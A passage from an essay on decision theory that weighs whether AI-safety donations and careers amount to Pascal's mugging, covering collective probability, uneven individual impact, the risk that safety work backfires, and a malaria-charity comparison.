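You prefer the AI safety charity to the malaria charity because a difference of 2 points counts. You prefer the malaria charity to the mixed one because you ignore the 1-point difference between them and two lives are better than one. But you prefer the mixed charity to the AI safety charity, because you ignore the 1-point difference there too and one life is better than none, so your preferences are circular. The 2-point threshold is unrealistically high, but a lower one produces the same circle with smaller differences in risk.

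Kosonen argues that people who ignore small probabilities have to ask whether everybody's efforts together have a reasonable chance of success. Otherwise they end up like the missile operators, who all hold their fire and let the asteroid hit. If they consider everybody's efforts, they can't dismiss AI safety just because one donor's effect is tiny. Using deliberately cautious figures, she estimates that spending $10,000 on AI safety lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion, and spending $1 billion lowers it by 1 in 100,000.

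The mugger can't use this argument to claim that his victims' payments also add up, as Kosonen explains in a footnote. He either has magical powers or he doesn't, so even if a googolplex of people (1 followed by a googol of zeros) pay him, the chance that any of them gets the reward is still tiny. Each missile, however, has its own chance of hitting.

Work on AI safety is probably somewhere in between. If the problem is almost impossible, everyone who works on it fails together, like the mugger's victims, but if success is within reach, an extra researcher may find what the others missed. Adding up contributions answers the charge of Pascal's mugging only if the whole effort has a reasonable chance of success, and adding them up can't establish that.

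Yudkowsky makes the same distinction. He had called 1 in 10,000 a bad chance to build a life around, and Wiblin's 1 in 17,000 is worse. But he later explained that his rule against multiplying tiny probabilities by huge payoffs applies to large projects, not to each extra dollar or hour spent on them. A reader who gave $100 to Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, had asked whether this was a bad reason to donate: MIRI had a decent chance of reducing the risk, and the $100 would raise that chance very slightly. Yudkowsky said that this wasn't Pascal's wager, because in any large effort that either succeeds or fails, each dollar has only a tiny share of the probability. It would be Pascal's wager if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny chance of working and somebody used the size of the payoff to shut down discussion of alternatives.

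A commenter under *Summary*, a forum post explaining Kosonen's argument, asked why anyone who wants the best outcome should care about the collective probability, since you can choose only among your own options. You don't control what other people do, and that is a good reason not to count their work as yours. But the collective probability matters to people who want to round their own effect down to zero, and somebody who simply maximises expected value doesn't do that, since they already give a one-in-a-million reduction a millionth of the weight of certain success.

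People may want to avoid long shots because they would like to be fairly sure of having helped. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, distinguish this wish from benevolence. In one example, Jon hears of a landslide in the next town. If it is severe, he can save six people and 14 will still die. If it is mild, he can save two and one will still die. He hopes it is severe, because then he can save more people. Greaves and colleagues argue that avoiding long shots because you might not make a difference yourself also conflicts with wanting the world to be better. When many people do this, they add, they can defeat their shared purpose. They don't say the wish is immoral, since people may have good reasons other than benevolence for how they live.

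The 10,000 people in the example are also unlikely to contribute equally. One of the models in *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* assumes that the 350 people already working on AI safety lower the risk by 10 percentage points in total, and that a tenth of them account for 90 percent of the effect. The average person then lowers the risk by 286 in a million, but the median person by only 31 in a million, so dividing the total equally overstates a typical person's effect about ninefold. That effect is still far above one in a million, but it depends on the assumed 10 percentage points, and the post itself calls its models "extremely naive". If the field lowers the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, the median person's effect falls to about one in 3 million.

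### Work that makes things worse

People who try to reduce the risk from AI could succeed or have no effect, but they could also increase the risk. A reader raised this with Thornley, adding that most people in the field think some respected projects are doing harm but disagree about which ones. Thornley agreed that anyone considering the work should count their chance of causing a catastrophe as well as their chance of averting one.

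*Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* quotes a speaker on the suggestion that publicising the danger of AI helped bring about DeepMind and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, and sped up AI in general. The speaker wasn't sure that this was true, or that it was clearly bad, but thought that people worried about AI had given it too little attention. The post also quotes advice that very good machine learning engineers should consider working for those two companies. If the suggestion about publicity is right, it isn't obvious whether that advice lowers or raises the risk.

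Safety research might also backfire. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne compare it to climbing equipment in *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* Good equipment lets a climber get higher before he falls, and safety measures that prevent small failures might similarly let companies build more powerful systems before a large failure happens. This worry is most serious if a large failure is bound to happen eventually. Safety research is still worth doing if good enough methods can prevent such a failure altogether.

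Work that is more likely to cause a catastrophe than to avert one isn't worth doing, however high p(doom) is. But that would be a reason to choose different work, and it has little to do with Pascal's mugging, in which the mugger is unlikely to use the wallet to do harm.

### Whose choices the charge affects

Critics who say that nobody can change the outcome can grant Irving his 50 percent, so they don't beg the question against him. They still need a tiny probability, and if they only assert that Wiblin's 1 in 17,000 is really one in a trillion, they are assuming what he disputes. But this probability is easier to argue for, because very few people ever decide what happens to eight billion others, and we know this without having any view about AI. Somebody who claims to be an exception should be able to say what they would do and why it might work.

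The objection is weak against public policy. To apply it there, the critic would have to show that all the measures a government could take, together, have almost no chance of helping or are as likely to do harm as good. That could be true if the problem is almost impossible to solve, but one person's lack of influence is no evidence for it.

The charge of Pascal's mugging is stronger against some personal choices. Somebody who admits that their work will almost certainly achieve nothing, can't describe any larger effort that it helps, and carries on only because the future might be enormous is reasoning like Bostrom's Pascal. A donor to a promising field isn't reasoning that way, even though a donation has far less effect than a career. The donor may not even need to count future lives to justify giving. By Kosonen's figures, $10,000 saves about 2.5 lives if it goes to the Against Malaria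 Foundation. She puts the chance that the same donation to AI safety prevents a catastrophe at 1 in 10 billion, assuming that the baseline risk is 0.1 percent over a century and that $1 billion removes a hundredth of it. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, that is 0.8 lives, so the malaria charity is the better choice. If the baseline risk is 5 percent and $1 billion still removes a hundredth of it, the same $10,000 saves 40 lives, and AI safety is the better choice.
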